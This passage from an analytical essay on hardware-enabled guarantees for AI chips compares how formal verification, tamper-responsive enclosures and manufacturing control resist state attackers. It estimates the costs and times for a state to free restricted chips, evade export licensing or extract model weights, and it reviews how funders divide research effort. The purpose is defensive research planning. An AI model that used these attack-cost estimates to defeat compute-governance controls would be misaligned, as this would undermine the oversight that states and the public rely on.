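If the software had a flaw, the state could free all 100,000 chips on the first day and reach the limit in 29 days. Without a flaw, it has to open the enclosures. At the earlier figure of ten hours per enclosure, 500 people can open about 274 a day and the state needs 145 days, so the proof gives other countries almost four extra months to respond. With 5,000 people, the state needs about 47 days, and the proof adds less than three weeks. The smaller gain may be more realistic, since Petrie and Aarne allow for thousands of experts.

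Even this delay depends on the state not having already opened its chips in secret. Earlier inspections therefore help determine how much warning other countries get after the breach.

The next funding should go toward measuring how often the tamper response destroys a chip when experienced attackers try to open it. Convincing rival states that the enclosure has no deliberate weaknesses will be as hard as showing that it can resist attack. Aarne and Petrie consider physical defences much less suited to formal verification than the processor's logic, and harder to check for deliberate weaknesses once the design is finished. They think an existing processor design could be checked and adapted, but suggest that rival states may have to design a new enclosure together and justify each choice to one another.

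Under another of their proposals, each bloc of countries would design and make the enclosures for the other bloc's chips. Because the blocs are rivals, each would have a strong reason to make the enclosures hard to open. They reject this arrangement for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could hide flaws in the licensing mechanism and use them to restrict the other's chips. A proof that both sides can check is a better basis for trust in that processor.

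If testing shows that experienced attackers can reliably defeat the tamper response, more work on the proof won't make enforcement work. States would do better to rely on agreements they can abandon quickly when a rival breaks the rules.

### A state holding exported chips without inspection

Guarantee hardware could also let one country govern the chips it sells to another without sending inspectors. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes exporting protected chips together with AI models that run only on such hardware, so that safeguards stay in place wherever the models go. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that such assurance could reduce the need for export controls. It adds that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing those controls, and would probably still want several layers of defence.

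The seller and its allies control manufacture in this case, so the buyer has less opportunity to add a backdoor. If this rules out the manufacturing route completely, then under the earlier costs the proof alone adds $31 million, the enclosure alone adds nothing, and the two together add $680 million. Averaged over the two orders in which they can be added, the proof accounts for slightly more than half of the total.

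Once the firmware is formally verified, the physical enclosure is the weakest part of the system. Even if the buyer wants to cheat secretly, the enclosure must respond to tampering and not just show signs of it, because nobody will inspect the seals. The seller sees only signed messages, and an intruder who steals the key could keep sending them. Further work should therefore go first to red-teaming the tamper response and key storage.

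Location checks have a more immediate problem. Longview Philanthropy mentions a prototype that times a chip's replies, but this method is secure only if the computer hosting the AI chip can be trusted, and the buyer owns that computer. A proof about the guarantee processor would not help if another machine could reply in its place, so the processor has to sign the reply inside the enclosure.

The buyer may fear that the seller has added a backdoor. It can check a public design and proof itself, but it would still want to compare some finished processors with the design. Longview Philanthropy recognises that possible backdoors could be a significant barrier to trust.

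Sellers can also stop renewing licences or refuse to supply more chips when a device misses its regular signal, options that treaty partners may lack. This pressure works best against buyers who depend on the seller, and much less well against a state that can make its own accelerators.

### Theft of one secret from one chip

If a state wants only to extract a foreign company's model weights from a chip in one of its own data centres, per-chip costs hardly matter. If the chip has the weak enclosure, the proof adds nothing, as in the earlier cost comparison.

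With the strong enclosure, a software flaw becomes the cheapest route of attack, so the proof matters. If the proof rules out that flaw, the next target would be a manufacturing backdoor, at $50 million. Until the enclosure is strengthened, it is what limits security, so further effort should go there first.

Splitting the model among several chips would not help much. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 500-gigabyte model needs at least seven. Opening seven strong enclosures would add only $35,000 to the $200 million the state has already spent learning to open one.

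The enclosure also has to work almost every time. If each attempt has only a 1% chance of reaching the weights before the device erases them, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-0.99^n.$$

If each attempt to extract a model from a chip independently has a 1% chance of success, a state that makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At $40,000 per chip, the ruined hardware would cost at most $4 million. A company that runs copies of its model on thousands of chips gives the state plenty of chances. A signing key unique to one device is safer against repeated attempts, because a failed attempt erases the only copy.

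Thieves could also try to send the weights out over the network. Longview Philanthropy wants devices that limit outgoing traffic from the machines that store a model. At a limit of 100 kilobytes per second, sending 500 gigabytes would take 58 days. The limit has a short, simple specification, which makes the device a good candidate for a proof. The device would not stop someone who reads the memory directly.

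### How roadmaps and funders divide the effort

Petrie and Aarne divide their proposed flexHEG programme into four main projects. Adding up their estimates gives the following totals.

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor, including a review of existing options | 12–44 |
| Reliable record of what the accelerators computed | About 24 |
| Automated checks of that record against the rules | At least 14 |
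| **Total** | **About 52–92** |

The enclosure takes 4% of the effort if every project meets its low estimate and 11% if every project meets its high one. That work adapts existing tamper-evident methods, so the enclosure works much better against a covert treaty breaker than an overt one. Most of the effort goes into learning what the chips have computed, and none of the three layers in the cost example reveals that.

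The roadmap has no separate project for formal verification or for control of manufacture. A proof as large as seL4's, including its tools, would take another 20 person-years, at least twice what Petrie and Aarne allow for the enclosure, and would increase the total by 22% to 38%. The processor team could reduce this work by starting from seL4 or an open-source security chip such as OpenTitan, both of which Petrie and Aarne call promising.

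Private funders have emphasised physical protection more. Longview Philanthropy expected to award $2 million to $10 million through a call that closed in June 2025. It sought prototypes, enclosures that fit existing Nvidia chips, and adversarial testing. It also considered funding an organisation to build flexHEG within two to three years. Its listed priorities did not include formal verification, and on backdoors it wanted only surveys and position papers.

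The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants totalling $4.1 million. The largest was $1.23 million for Amodo Design, and TamperSec was to receive $461,000, or 11% of the total. Almost all the grants were for general support, so the list doesn't show how much went to each layer. The fund normally required grantees to publish their designs but allowed exceptions for tamper-evident components, since publication might make those easier to defeat.

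The Institute for Progress recommends a three-year public programme costing about $30 million. It would cover the guarantee processor, the enclosure, secure updates and the link to the accelerator's data, but the proposal doesn't divide the budget among them.

ARIA's *Funding opportunities* includes an open £20 million call to test whether AI can make formal verification practical for cyber defence. ARIA wants to give three to six teams roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Red teams would then attack the software. The call isn't specific to AI chips, but a flexHEG project might be able to reuse some of the resulting components and tools.

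This makes the funders' emphasis on enclosures fairly sensible. Researchers already know how to prove a small program correct and can borrow from work done for other purposes. Nobody has shown that an enclosure can protect a hot, heavily connected AI chip from a state. A research budget should favour the uncertain problem, even if the proof would account for more of the gain in a finished system. Funders still need to plan for the proof, because a strong enclosure around exploitable firmware added nothing in the three-layer example.

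Control of manufacturing looks more neglected. In the same example, the proof and the strong enclosure together gained only $30 million without supply control. Baker and colleagues do list one relevant open challenge, determining whether a scan of a finished chip matches its design code. Private funders could pay for better scanning methods, but only governments and chipmakers can give inspectors access to the factories.
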